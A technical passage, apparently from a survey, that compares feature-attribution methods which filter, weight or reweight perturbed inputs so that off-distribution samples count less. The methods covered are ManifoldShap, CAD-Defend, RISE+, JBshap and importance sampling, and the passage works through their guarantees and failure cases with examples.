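1. Keep the features in $S$ and feature $i$ at their original values, and draw replacements for the others. If the result lies outside $\mathcal{Z}$, draw again until one lies inside.
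2. Do the same with only the features in $S$ kept.
3. Subtract the model's output on the second accepted input from its output on the first.

Averaging these differences over many random orders estimates the Shapley value without evaluating all $2^d$ coalitions. The model runs on two inputs per order, no matter how many draws the detector rejects. If the detector accepts a fraction $a$ of draws, each loop takes $1/a$ draws on average.

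The published algorithm has no stopping rule, so it would run forever if it rejected every sample for a coalition. Adding a limit and skipping the orders that exceed it would fix this, but the score would then leave out the coalitions whose fixed features are hardest to match.

Another variant uses rejection sampling to generate training examples for a neural network, which learns to predict the filtered average directly from the fixed features. When few samples for a coalition survive the filter, the network can learn from similar inputs, but it introduces its own errors. For conditional Shapley values, Taufiq and colleagues object that training such a network is harder than training the model being explained, and the same objection seems to apply here.

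### How many perturbed inputs survive

According to Taufiq and colleagues, estimating ManifoldShap takes no more computation than estimating the marginal averages, apart from training the detector. This is true for the same number of draws, but reaching the same precision generally takes more draws because filtering discards some of them. The standard error of a mean over $n$ draws is $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outputs. If filtering accepts a fraction $a$ of the draws, the standard error becomes roughly $s/\sqrt{an}$. At an acceptance rate of 1%, 1,000 draws leave about 10, and the standard error grows about tenfold if the outputs vary as much inside $\mathcal{Z}$ as outside.

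With $s=0.3$, for example, the standard error rises from 0.009 to 0.095. A feature's contribution to one coalition is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error can reach 0.13. Averaging over many coalitions reduces the error of the final score, but 0.13 is large compared with attributions like the 0.25 above.

The acceptance rate also varies between coalitions. For example, suppose 20 binary features form ten independent pairs, each behaving like $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the rows in which every pair matches. If ten features are held fixed and they make up five complete pairs, the other five pairs are copied together from a real row and all match about 90% of the time. If the ten fixed features are one from each pair, each replaced feature matches its partner only by chance, and all ten match in one of 1,024 draws on average. With 1,000 draws, there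 is then a 38% chance that no sample is accepted, which makes the estimate zero divided by zero.

For most continuous data, the condition that every coalition has some chance of landing in $\mathcal{Z}$ holds in theory, because the explained input lies inside the region and so do inputs close enough to it. But that chance can be so small that sampling almost never produces such an input.

Having many features doesn't by itself make acceptance low. In one experiment, Taufiq and colleagues used rejection sampling with up to 500 features, all correlated at 0.9 with one another. These features behave like noisy copies of one common factor, so a spliced row looks realistic whenever its two source rows have similar values of that factor. Acceptance becomes low when the two parts have to match in many independent ways, as with the ten pairs.

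The share of samples kept also depends on the input being explained. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.99 and the region holds 99% of the data. If we fix $x_1$ and replace $x_2$ with draws from its marginal distribution, about 33% of the draws fall inside the region when $x_1$ is at its mean, 20% when it is one standard deviation above, and 4% when it is two above. Explanations of more unusual inputs are therefore noisier, because fewer samples are left to compute them.

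Neither Taufiq and colleagues nor Carmichael and Scheirer report acceptance rates, but the accuracy of Carmichael and Scheirer's random forests limits how many perturbed rows those forests could accept. A balanced accuracy of 0.99 on LIME's rows means that the error rates on real and perturbed rows add up to about 2%, so at most 2 to 3% of the perturbed rows can pass as real. Carmichael and Scheirer draw 5,000 samples for each LIME explanation, of which no more than about 150 would survive. For SHAP's rows, after allowing for the real rows that the forests misclassify, at most about 40% could pass on German credit records and about 30% on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime. A detector that was not trained to recognise these perturbations might accept more.

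### Filtering inside LIME and SHAP

Carmichael and Scheirer also designed a filter for auditors, called CAD-Defend, which changes only how LIME and SHAP collect their samples. The explanation method generates its usual batch of perturbed inputs. CAD-Defend runs the model on them, scores the outputs with a conditional anomaly detector such as KNN-CAD, and discards every sample that scores below a cut-off. It then generates replacements and filters them the same way until the batch is complete. LIME or SHAP then fits its linear model to this batch.

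If the detector fits the data badly or the cut-off is too high, every sample may fail. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest limiting the number of rounds or lowering the cut-off, though they expect an auditor to care more about a faithful explanation than a fast one. They also take SHAP's replacement values from just 20 representative points, so each coalition has only 20 possible perturbed inputs. If all of them fail, more rounds can't help because they draw from the same 20.

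Knab and colleagues list another LIME variant that excludes anomalous samples far from the local neighbourhood. CAD-Defend filters samples based on the model's output rather than the input, so it has to query the model even for samples it rejects, whereas ManifoldShap can filter samples before querying the model. Queries may be expensive if the model is accessed through a paid interface, and Carmichael and Scheirer advise limiting the query rate so that the company under audit doesn't become suspicious.

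Their experiments use 15 neighbours, the maximum distance within each group and a cut-off of 0.75. A sample is kept if all 15 neighbours share its label, or if the farthest neighbour with the other label is at least three times as far away as the farthest with the same label. The 15 nearest rows will often lie at similar distances, so in many cases a sample is kept only if all 15 share its label. Near the model's decision boundary, neighbours have different labels even when the model has no hidden behaviour. The filter therefore tends to remove samples from the area where a small change in a feature can alter the decision.

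In the earlier example of three features that always match, if the reference set holds many copies of $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, these settings discard $(0,1,1)$, the perturbed input that reveals the influence of $x_1$. With $x_2$ and $x_3$ held at 1, only $(1,1,1)$ remains, so in a method that averages within each coalition, adding $x_1$ to these two features would appear to change nothing.

LIME does better here because it fits one regression to the whole batch. The remaining samples include $(1,0,1)$, on which model A returns 1, and $(0,1,0)$, on which it returns 0, so the regression still gives all the weight to $x_1$. This works because model A is linear. A stricter filter that kept only $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ would leave the three features equal in every sample, so no regression could separate their effects.

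CAD-Defend also weights the surviving samples differently from ManifoldShap. ManifoldShap divides by each coalition's acceptance rate, so a coalition with few survivors has a noisy value but keeps its proper weight in the Shapley formula. CAD-Defend refills the batch as a whole, so combinations that the filter often rejects make up less of the final batch, and the linear model fits them less closely.

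### Robustness guarantees

The model's behavior outside $\mathcal{Z}$ has no effect on ManifoldShap. Taufiq and colleagues derive two guarantees from this. The first applies to two models that differ by at most $\delta$ at every point of $\mathcal{Z}$ and by any amount elsewhere. Their values for any coalition differ by at most $\delta$, because each value is an average over points in $\mathcal{Z}$. The Shapley value of a feature averages differences between pairs of such values, so it differs by at most $2\delta$ between the models. Models A and B agree on both points of $\mathcal{Z}$, so $\delta=0$ and their attributions are identical.

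The second guarantee is for $\mathcal{D}_\epsilon$, the region above a density cut-off $\epsilon$. It assumes that

$$|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x,$$

which lets the models differ more where data are scarcer. Inside the region $p(x)$ exceeds $\epsilon$, so the models differ by at most $\delta/\epsilon$ there, and so do the coalition values. For two independent standard normal features, a region that holds 90% of the data has $1/\epsilon\approx63$, and one that holds 99% has $1/\epsilon\approx628$. These factors mean little on their own, because measuring a feature in other units changes $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ together. What they do show is that the guarantee weakens as the region grows.

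Marginal and conditional values satisfy neither guarantee with any finite factor. The proof for the first guarantee uses a second model whose outputs grow without limit outside the region, which shifts the average over the data. A classifier that returns probabilities has outputs between 0 and 1, so if the region holds 99% of the data, this average can shift by at most 0.01. Marginal values are still fragile because far more than 1% of the perturbed inputs may fall outside the region in other coalitions. For conditional values, the lack of a guarantee is less serious than it sounds.

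The guarantee for $\mathcal{Z}$ covers whatever region the detector accepts. If the detector accepts some unrealistic inputs, the model's behaviour on them still affects the attribution. Both guarantees concern exact averages, so estimating those averages from samples adds error. Satisfying the guarantees also doesn't ensure that the attribution is right, because a value function that assigns 0 to every coalition would satisfy both.

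Taufiq and colleagues therefore add a result about how far filtering moves $p_S$. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. No distribution confined to $\mathcal{Z}$ is closer to $p_S$ than the filtered one. Some others are equally close, but the filtered distribution also keeps the remaining samples in their original proportions.

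The distance is $1-a$, the share of perturbed inputs that the filter discards. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, filtering can therefore change a coalition's value by at most $1-a$. The running example reaches this limit when only $x_2$ is fixed, because the filter discards half of the inputs and A's value rises from 0.5 to 1.

### Choosing the cut-off

As $\mathcal{Z}$ expands to cover every input, ManifoldShap becomes the marginal Shapley value, which depends on unrealistic inputs. Shrinking $\mathcal{Z}$ reduces that dependence but moves the attribution further from the effect of setting each feature separately. In the running example, the attributions change abruptly. Both models get $(0.25,\,0.25)$ if the analyst keeps 98% of the data, but they get their marginal attributions if the analyst keeps 99%.

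Taufiq and colleagues tested this trade-off on data in which $x_2$ follows the sine of $x_1$ with a little noise. The model returned $x_1$, so the marginal score of $x_2$ was exactly 0. As the region shrank from all of the data to 90% and then 85% of it, the ManifoldShap scores for $x_2$ spread out but remained closer to 0 than the conditional scores. At 80%, the ManifoldShap scores were no longer centred on 0.

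Even a filter that keeps nearly all the data can make ManifoldShap scores resemble conditional ones if the data fill only a small part of the space. In another test, the region held 99% of the data, and the correlation between two normally distributed features rose in steps to 0.99. At 0.99, the ManifoldShap scores looked much like the conditional ones because the region had become a narrow strip in which the value of one feature nearly determines the other. The acceptance rate measures how much the filter changes the calculation, and it can differ greatly from the share of real rows kept. In the running example, the filter removes only 2% of the real rows but half of the perturbed inputs for two of the four coalitions.

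*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that any paper reporting Shapley attributions name the value function used. A filtered value function can give the same model attributions of $(0.5,\,0)$ or $(0.25,\,0.25)$, so readers also need to know the detector, the cut-off and the acceptance rates.

Qiu and colleagues object to any hard cut-off because it treats all the samples above it alike, although some are more realistic than others, and because they doubt that end users can tune it. Setting the cut-off by the share of real data to keep partly answers the second objection. The user still has to pick the share, but once the model has run on all the perturbed inputs, trying several takes little extra compute, because changing the cut-off only changes which stored outputs go into the average. If the ranking of the features changes between 95% and 99%, the user knows not to rely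 on it.

Weighting the remaining inputs equally also has an advantage, because the detector only has to put each input on the correct side of the cut-off. In a test with 50 features, Taufiq and colleagues found that ManifoldShap ranked the right feature first for 80% of inputs with a crude density estimate and 81% with the exact density. If inputs were weighted by their scores instead, the size of every score would matter. The guarantee for $\mathcal{Z}$ would also be weaker if unrealistic inputs kept even a small positive weight, since a large enough change in the model's output on those inputs could still alter the attribution.

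But the objection holds for inputs near the cut-off. Two perturbed inputs that are almost equally realistic can fall on opposite sides of it, so one gets full weight and the other gets none.

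## Multiplying the model's output by the inlier score

A detector that returns a score between 0 and 1 can be used without a cut-off. Qiu and colleagues run the model on every perturbed image, multiply each output by that image's inlier score, and give the explanation method the product instead. An image with a score of 0.75 keeps three quarters of its output, and two images that are almost equally realistic are scaled by almost the same factor.

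The justification is the rule for joint probabilities. A classifier has learned only from images in the data distribution, so its output for class $y$ can be read as the probability of $y$ given the perturbed image $P$ and given that $P$ belongs to that distribution. Writing "in" for that membership,

$$p(y,\text{in}\mid P)=p(y\mid\text{in},P)\;p(\text{in}\mid P).$$

The inlier score $s(P)$, a rescaled similarity to the nearest class centre, replaces the last factor. The product is then the probability that $P$ is realistic and shows, say, a dog.

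The identity is correct, but an attribution should measure how hiding a feature affects the model's output. The joint probability falls whenever either factor falls, so a drop may come from the detector alone.

### RISE+, OCCLUSION+ and LIME+

RISE averages the outputs over random masks that leave a pixel visible. RISE+ puts the product into the same sum:

$$S^{+}(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)\,s(M_i\odot I)\,f(M_i\odot I)}{N\,\bar m}$$

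The denominator is still the number of masks times the average mask value. It doesn't include the inlier scores, and this causes most of the problems described below.

Occlusion subtracts the output on the image with one patch covered from the output on the original. With $P_\lambda$ for the copy in which the patch at $\lambda$ is covered, OCCLUSION+ computes

$$S^{+}(\lambda)=f(I)-s(P_\lambda)\,f(P_\lambda).$$

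The original image keeps its full output because its inlier score is 1 by definition.

Qiu and colleagues describe LIME+ in words, without a formula. Applying the same product to LIME's regression gives

$$\min_w\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(s(z)f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

so the small linear model is fitted to the discounted outputs. One could also move $s(z)$ out of the bracket and multiply $\pi_x(z)$ by it, which sounds like nearly the same thing but behaves very differently, as the next example shows.

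The conference version, *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), covers the same three methods and also combines inlier scores with the model's outputs. It claims to be the first to point out what it calls the degradation problem of RISE, in which masking barely changes the output.

### When hiding a patch changes nothing

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a dog probability of 0.9, and still returns 0.9 whichever patch we hide. Hiding one patch produces a copy with an inlier score of 0.6, and hiding another produces a copy with a score of 0.9. The OCCLUSION+ saliencies are

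$$0.9-0.6\times0.9=0.36\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9-0.9\times0.9=0.09.$$

Ordinary occlusion correctly gives 0 for both patches. This follows from the published formula rather than from a measurement, but it assumes nothing unusual about the detector.

Rearranging the formula shows how far the problem extends beyond constant outputs:

$$f(I)-s(P)f(P)=\bigl[f(I)-f(P)\bigr]+\bigl(1-s(P)\bigr)f(P)$$

The bracketed term is ordinary occlusion. The other term raises a patch's saliency when hiding it makes the image unrealistic. This increase is largest when the model still recognises the object without the patch, which is when the patch matters least. Suppose hiding a third patch lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.6 and produces an image with an inlier score of 0.95. The third patch's saliency is 0.33, so it ranks below the first patch, even though hiding the first patch has no effect on the output.

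The same classifier's output for "not a dog" is 0.1 throughout. The first patch gets $0.1-0.6\times0.1=0.04$ for this output, so it counts as evidence both for and against a dog.

The reason is that multiplying by $s$ amounts to mixing the output with zero:

$$s\,f=s\cdot f+(1-s)\cdot 0$$

OCCLUSION+ therefore treats an unrealistic copy partly as if the model had returned 0 for it. For a classifier, an output of 0 means certainty that the class is absent, so it isn't neutral. A weighted average instead gives an unreliable sample less influence and the other samples correspondingly more.

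For RISE+, set the output to a constant $c$ in the formula. What remains is

$$S^{+}(\lambda)=c\cdot\frac{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)\,s(M_i\odot I)}{N\,\bar m},$$

which, apart from $c$ and sampling noise, is the average inlier score of the copies in which the pixel is visible. If those copies average 0.8 for a pixel on the dog's head and 0.5 for a pixel in the sky, a model that always returns 0.9 gets saliencies of 0.72 and 0.45. Any other constant model gets the same map in a different brightness. This too is a derivation from the published formula. Ordinary RISE would give a flat map, which is uninformative to look at but correct about the effect of those masks.

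RISE+ maps for images with the degradation problem come close to this case, although Qiu and colleagues judged them reasonable. Almost any other model with a steady output would produce the same map.

When the output does vary, the two influences mix. Averaging over the masks that show pixel $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}[s f]=\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[f]+\operatorname{Cov}(s,f).$$

Suppose the covariance is zero, and the model's average output is 0.5 when one pixel is visible and 0.6 when another is. Multiplying these by average inlier scores of 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.40 and 0.36, which reverses the order of the pixels. If the inlier scores differ little across pixels and the outputs differ a lot, RISE+ and RISE will mostly agree.

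LIME+ has the same defect when the product is inside the bracket. If the model always outputs $c$, LIME+ fits a linear function to $c\,s(z)$, so every patch whose removal lowers the inlier score gets a positive weight. If $s(z)$ is in the sample weight instead, a linear model with an intercept fits the constant exactly and gives every patch a weight of zero.

### Joint Baseline Shapley

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, arrive at a product from a different direction. They replace missing features with the values of a fixed reference input $x'$, called the baseline, which might be all zeros or the average of the data. Their value function, Joint Baseline Shapley or JBshap, multiplies the output on the spliced input by the data density there:

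$$v_J(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

A version with random baselines, RJBshap, draws the replacement values from a distribution $p_b$ and averages the product.

In the running example, take $(1,1)$ as the explained input and $(0,0)$ as the baseline. Model A returns $x_1$, so its coalition values are 0 with nothing fixed, $1\times0.01=0.01$ with $x_1$ fixed, 0 with $x_2$ fixed, and 0.49 with both. The attributions are

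$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.01-0)+\tfrac12(0.49-0)=0.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(0.49-0.01)=0.24.$$

Model B gets attributions of $(0.24,\,0.25)$. The two models agree on 98% of the data, and their attributions now differ by only 0.01 per feature. But Model B's attributions add up to 0.49, while the prediction minus the baseline prediction is 1.

Yeh and colleagues derive the product from seven axioms, which are requirements on the value function rather than on the Shapley values themselves:

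- Linearity: a weighted sum of models gives the same weighted sum of values, and so does a weighted sum of densities.
- Symmetry: if the model, the density, the input and the baseline all treat two features alike, adding either feature to a coalition gives the same value.
- Dummy player: a feature that affects neither the model nor the density doesn't change the value.
- Null player: the value of the empty coalition depends only on the output and the density at the baseline.
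- Efficiency: the value of all features minus the value of none is $f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$.
- Set relevance: the value of $S$ depends only on how the model and the density behave when the features in $S$ equal $x_S$.
- Strong T-robustness: if $|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\epsilon$ for every $x$, the values for the two models differ by at most $T\epsilon$.

Their theorem is that only JBshap satisfies all seven axioms. To prove it, we can use set relevance to replace $f$ and $p$ with versions in which the features in $S$ are fixed at $x_S$, without changing the value of $S$. Those features are now dummies, so the value of $S$ equals the value of the empty coalition. By the null-player axiom, that value depends only on two numbers, the output and the density at $(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$. Linearity in each number leaves $C\,f\,p$ for some constant $C$, and efficiency sets $C=1$.

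Robustness holds with $T=1$ because each value involves a single input, where the two products differ by $|f_1-f_2|\,p\le\epsilon$. Averaging over random baselines doesn't weaken this bound.

The uniqueness result relies on an efficiency axiom that already includes the product. Yeh and colleagues remark that the proof needs efficiency only to fix the constant, but this depends on how one reads linearity. In the main text, densities can be combined with any non-negative weights, so doubling the density must double the value. An appendix adds that the weights sum to 1, which makes more sense, since twice a probability density isn't a probability density. With that restriction, the argument only narrows the value to the form $f\cdot(a+b\,p)$. This form includes the plain output, with $a=1$ and $b=0$, which satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy player, null player and set relevance. Only efficiency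 and robustness exclude it, so anyone who doubts that the density belongs in the value has to reject both. Efficiency is easy to reject because it assumes the product, but robustness is a separate reason for including the density.

The dummy axiom is also weaker than it sounds, because it guarantees a zero score only for features that neither the model nor the density depends on. For example, Model A does not depend on $x_2$, but $x_2$ still gets nearly half the credit.

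A constant model can get nonzero scores here as well. Suppose the model returns 1 for every input, and we explain the rare row $(1,0)$ against the baseline $(0,0)$. The value is 0.49 whenever $x_1$ is missing and 0.01 whenever it is present, so $x_1$ gets $-0.48$ and $x_2$ gets 0. The nonzero score comes entirely from the rarity of mismatched rows, since the model's output never changes.

### A model that the density cancels

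Taufiq and colleagues give an example in which the product points at the wrong feature altogether. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal features, and let the model be $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$, which uses only $x_1$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, and the two cancel:

$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

The product depends only on $x_2$, so RJBshap gives $x_1$ a score of zero for every input and gives all the credit to $x_2$, which the model ignores.

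They also ran the example on 500 sampled inputs, using the exact density for RJBshap. RJBshap ranked $x_2$ first for all 500. The marginal Shapley value ranked $x_1$ first for all 500, and ManifoldShap did so for over 98% when its region held 99.9% of the data.

In this example, the average of $\exp(x_1^2/2)$ over a standard normal feature is infinite, so the exact marginal attributions used for comparison don't exist, even though any finite sample gives a finite estimate. Truncating both feature distributions at $\pm3$ fixes this, preserves the cancellation, and makes the average output 2.40. At the input $(2,0)$, the model returns 7.39, and the marginal attributions are 4.99 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. RJBshap, with replacements drawn from each feature's own distribution, gives 0 for $x_1$ and 0.05 for $x_2$.

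Exact cancellation requires a model built to produce it, and Taufiq and colleagues say they built theirs that way. Partial cancellation should be much more common, because the output only has to rise as the data get sparser. Models of insurance losses or equipment failure often behave this way, and when they do, attributions computed from the product will understate the importance of features that push an input into the sparse region.

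A better density estimate does not necessarily help either. In the 50-feature test by Taufiq and colleagues, ManifoldShap ranked the right feature first for about 80% of inputs even with a crude density estimate. RJBshap did so for 17.5%, 15% and 10% as longer training reduced the density error, and for 13.1% with the exact density. Taufiq and colleagues present RJBshap's results as sensitivity to density errors, but its result with the exact density suggests that multiplying the output by the density was the larger problem.

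JBshap also lacks ManifoldShap's other guarantee, which covers models that agree inside a region and differ by any amount outside it. At $(1,0)$ in the running example, the density is 0.01, so changing the model's output there by 1,000 changes a coalition's value by 10. This matters for models with unbounded outputs. For a classifier that returns probabilities, the coalition's value can change by at most 0.01.

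### The case for letting density count

Yeh and colleagues intend JBshap to depend on the density. They note that it is the ordinary baseline method applied to $f(x)p(x)$ instead of $f(x)$. If a classifier has learned the true probability $p(y\mid x)$, multiplying by $p(x)$ gives $p(y,x)$, the joint density of the label and the input. A JBshap score then describes how a feature helps make this combination of input and label plausible. That is nearly the quantity in Qiu and colleagues' argument, and it is a coherent thing to explain. In one photograph of an alligator, JBshap highlighted the head, while two other value functions highlighted the whole animal. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the head may matter to both the prediction and the density.

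The practical argument for JBshap is that it takes less computation than conditional Shapley values. Those require either sampling from a conditional distribution, which takes 10 to 100 model runs per coalition by the JBshap paper's estimate, or training a second network to predict the conditional averages. With a fixed baseline, JBshap needs one model run and one density per coalition. The density comes from a classifier trained to tell real inputs from masked ones, whose odds $c/(1-c)$ are proportional to the density if all the masked inputs are equally likely. On a 50-class part of ImageNet, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the network that predicts conditional averages.

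When there are many features, the usual baseline, the average of the data, can have a density billions of times that of a typical row. The total to be divided among the features, $f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$, would then be almost entirely the baseline's term, whatever the model predicts for $x$. In their tabular experiment, Yeh and colleagues avoid such extremes by clipping the classifier's output to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no input gets more than 9,801 times the weight of another. In practice, this weight is closer to an inlier score than to a density.

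For images, they face the opposite imbalance, in which masked copies have almost no density. They therefore set the value to zero for every coalition that keeps less than 80% of the features, and skip the calculation for a feature that joins in the first 80% of a random order. The resulting scores measure what features add when most of the image is already present. They give little information about what the model could do with a small part of the image, whereas ordinary Shapley values give equal total weight to coalitions of every size.

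### Dividing by the summed scores

The constant-output errors disappear if the sum of the scores replaces the fixed denominator. For RISE+ this gives

$$\tilde S(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)\,s(M_i\odot I)\,f(M_i\odot I)}{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)\,s(M_i\odot I)},$$

which is a true weighted average. A constant output of 0.9 comes out as 0.9 at every pixel. Adding a constant to the model shifts the whole map by that constant, and explaining "not a dog" turns the map upside down, as it should. It is the same ratio that ManifoldShap uses when its detector returns probabilities.

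Occlusion makes only one covered copy for each patch, so dividing by the inlier score cancels it ($s f/s=f$) and the result is the same as ordinary occlusion. The detector can only help if the method fills each patch in several ways. Suppose the original output is 0.9, a grey filling gives 0.3 with an inlier score of 0.2, and a blurred filling gives 0.8 with a score of 0.8. The weighted average is 0.70, so the saliency is 0.20. The saliency would be 0.35 with an unweighted average, and 0.55 if the products were averaged without dividing by the scores.

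JBshap with a fixed baseline also has one input per coalition, so dividing by the density undoes the weighting. The division is useful with random baselines. In the running example, with $x_2=1$ fixed and $x_1$ drawn from its column, RJBshap gives $\tfrac12\times0.49=0.245$ for model A. Dividing by the average density, 0.25, gives 0.98, exactly the conditional value. The division also avoids the cancellation problem. For the truncated version of Taufiq and colleagues' example, the divided scores at $(2,0)$ are about 5.98 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

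Yeh and colleagues give two reasons for not dividing. The first is that the exact denominator requires an integral over all the missing features, but an estimate can instead add up the scores of the samples already drawn. The second reason, robustness, is harder to answer. If every copy for a coalition has a score of 0.01, division makes their weights sum to one, so the model's output on unrealistic inputs determines the value again. Without division, the value is close to zero, which is stable but isn't an estimate of what the model does.

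No weighted average can satisfy the robustness axiom with one constant $T$ for all distributions. For example, a model that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1 differ by 1 everywhere. If the data are spread evenly over 1,000 possible rows, $|f_1-f_2|\,p$ is 0.001, but any weighted average of the outputs still differs by 1 between the two models. $T$ would therefore have to be at least 1,000, and larger if the data were spread over more rows. JBshap satisfies the axiom because it gives these two models values of 0 and 0.001, but 0.001 is the wrong answer for a model that always returns 1. No method can provide this guarantee and also give the correct answer for constant models.

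Division also doesn't guarantee that the scores are the right weights. RJBshap matched the conditional value above because both values of $x_1$ are equally common. Suppose instead that a replaced feature is independent of the others and takes one value in 90% of rows and another in the rest. Drawing from the column already produces the common value 90% of the time. Weighting by the density counts its frequency again, so it gets $0.9^2/(0.9^2+0.1^2)\approx99\%$ of the weight. The correct weights depend on how the samples were drawn.

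## Reweighting samples by importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. The distribution we want to average over is the target, with density $\pi$, and the distribution that produces the samples is the proposal, with density $q$. Each sample $z$ gets an importance weight equal to their ratio:

$$w(z)=\frac{\pi(z)}{q(z)}$$

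A value that appears twice as often in the samples as in the target distribution gets a weight of 1/2. Dividing by $q$ also prevents the double counting caused by weighting by the density alone. If a feature is independent of the others and is sampled from its own column, every weight is 1.

The method works because multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves an integral unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]=\int f(z)\,\frac{\pi(z)}{q(z)}\,q(z)\,dz=\mathbb{E}_{q}[w f]$$

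*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives two ways to estimate this from samples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of the proposal. The plain estimator divides by the number of samples, and the self-normalised one divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_k w(z_k)f(z_k),\qquad \tilde\mu=\frac{\sum_k w(z_k)f(z_k)}{\sum_k w(z_k)}$$

The plain estimator is unbiased but needs the exact weights. The self-normalised estimator needs them only up to a constant factor, which cancels.

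### From marginal samples to conditional values

In a marginal Shapley method, the proposal is $p(X_{\bar S})$. To get conditional values from the same samples, we take $p(X_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$ as the target. The weight is then

$$w=\frac{p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)}{p(x_{\bar S})}=\frac{p(x_S,x_{\bar S})}{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}.$$

The importance weight is the ratio of how often a combination occurs to how often it would occur if the fixed and replaced parts were independent. Within one coalition, $p(x_S)$ is constant, so it cancels in the self-normalised estimator.

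In the running example, the weights for $x_1$ held at 1 are:

| Perturbed input | Share of samples | Share of real rows with $x_1=1$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| (1,0) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Model B returns $x_2$, so its average output rises from 0.5 to $0.5\times1.96\times1=0.98$. Model A returns $x_1$, and its average stays at 1. Holding $x_2$ instead swaps the two averages. The attributions therefore match the earlier conditional ones, $(0.26,\,0.24)$ for model A and $(0.24,\,0.26)$ for model B, even though every sample came from the marginal distribution.

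With a finite sample, the two estimators can differ noticeably. Suppose 55 of 100 draws are $(1,1)$ and 45 are $(1,0)$, which is an ordinary fluctuation. The weights then add up to 109.6. For model A, the plain estimate is 1.096, an impossible average for a model that never returns more than 1, while the self-normalised estimate is exactly 1. For model B, the plain estimate is 1.078 and the self-normalised estimate is 0.984. *Importance Sampling with the Integrated Nested Laplace Approximation* (2021) describes self-normalised estimates as slightly biased but usually less variable.

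Both estimators require the proposal $q$ to be positive wherever the target $\pi$ is. Drawing replacements from the data satisfies this in principle, because any values that occur together with $x_S$ also occur in the data as a whole. For discrete features, it also keeps the weight from exceeding $1/p(x_S)$, which is 2 in the example. A method that always fills a hidden patch with grey doesn't meet the requirement, so no choice of weights can correct its estimates.

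### How many samples the weights leave

Uneven weights make an estimate noisier, because a few samples determine most of it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_k w_k\bigr)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to $n$, when all the weights are equal (*A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation*, 2021). Filtering gives each sample a weight of 0 or 1, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of samples kept, and the effective share of the batch, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$, is its acceptance rate.

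The formula is an approximation to a ratio of two variances, that of an average over direct draws from the target and that of the weighted average. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it in two steps. For large $n$, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is about

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[w^2(f-\mu)^2\bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is the target average. If the squared deviation $(f-\mu)^2$ is unrelated to the weight, this is the variance of direct sampling multiplied by $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$, so the effective share is $1/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$. With $x_1$ held at 1 it comes to

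$$\frac{1}{\tfrac12(1.96^2+0.04^2)}\approx0.52.$$

A filter that keeps only $(1,1)$ leaves 50%, so here weighting and filtering cost about the same.

The assumption in the second step fails badly in this example. For model B, 100 weighted draws give a standard error of about 0.004, compared with 0.014 for 100 draws from the true conditional distribution. The weighted draws are as precise as about 1,280 direct ones, rather than 52. Direct sampling produces the mismatched row only about twice in 100 draws, and the estimate depends on whether it comes up once or four times. Marginal sampling produces it about 50 times, with a weight that is known exactly. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) mentions such exceptions, in which sampling from a well-chosen proposal gives better estimates than sampling from the target. The effective sample size describes how uneven the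 weights are, and it's a fair guide to precision only when the model's outputs don't vary with the weights.

With more features, the weights usually become much more uneven. The weight is often a product of many factors, so its logarithm is a sum and tends towards a normal distribution. If $\log w$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$, then $\mathbb{E}[w]=e^{m+v/2}$ and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{2m+2v}$, so the effective share is

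$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=e^{-v}.$$

At $v=3$, the effective sample size is 5% of the actual sample size, so 1,000 samples are equivalent to 50. At $v=7$, they are equivalent to about one. If each additional feature adds the same amount to $v$, the number of samples needed to maintain a given effective sample size grows exponentially with the number of features.

Strong correlation can have this effect with only two features. For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, holding $x_1$ at $a$ gives an effective share of

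$$\sqrt{1-\rho^4}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\rho^2a^2}{1+\rho^2}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$ the share is 97% when $x_1$ is at its mean and 44% when it is two standard deviations above. With $\rho=0.99$ it is much lower, and also lower than the acceptance rate of a filter whose region holds 99% of the data:

| Value of $x_1$ | Accepted by the filter | Effective share with exact weights |
|---|---|---|
| at the mean | 33% | 20% |
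| one standard deviation above | 20% | 12% |
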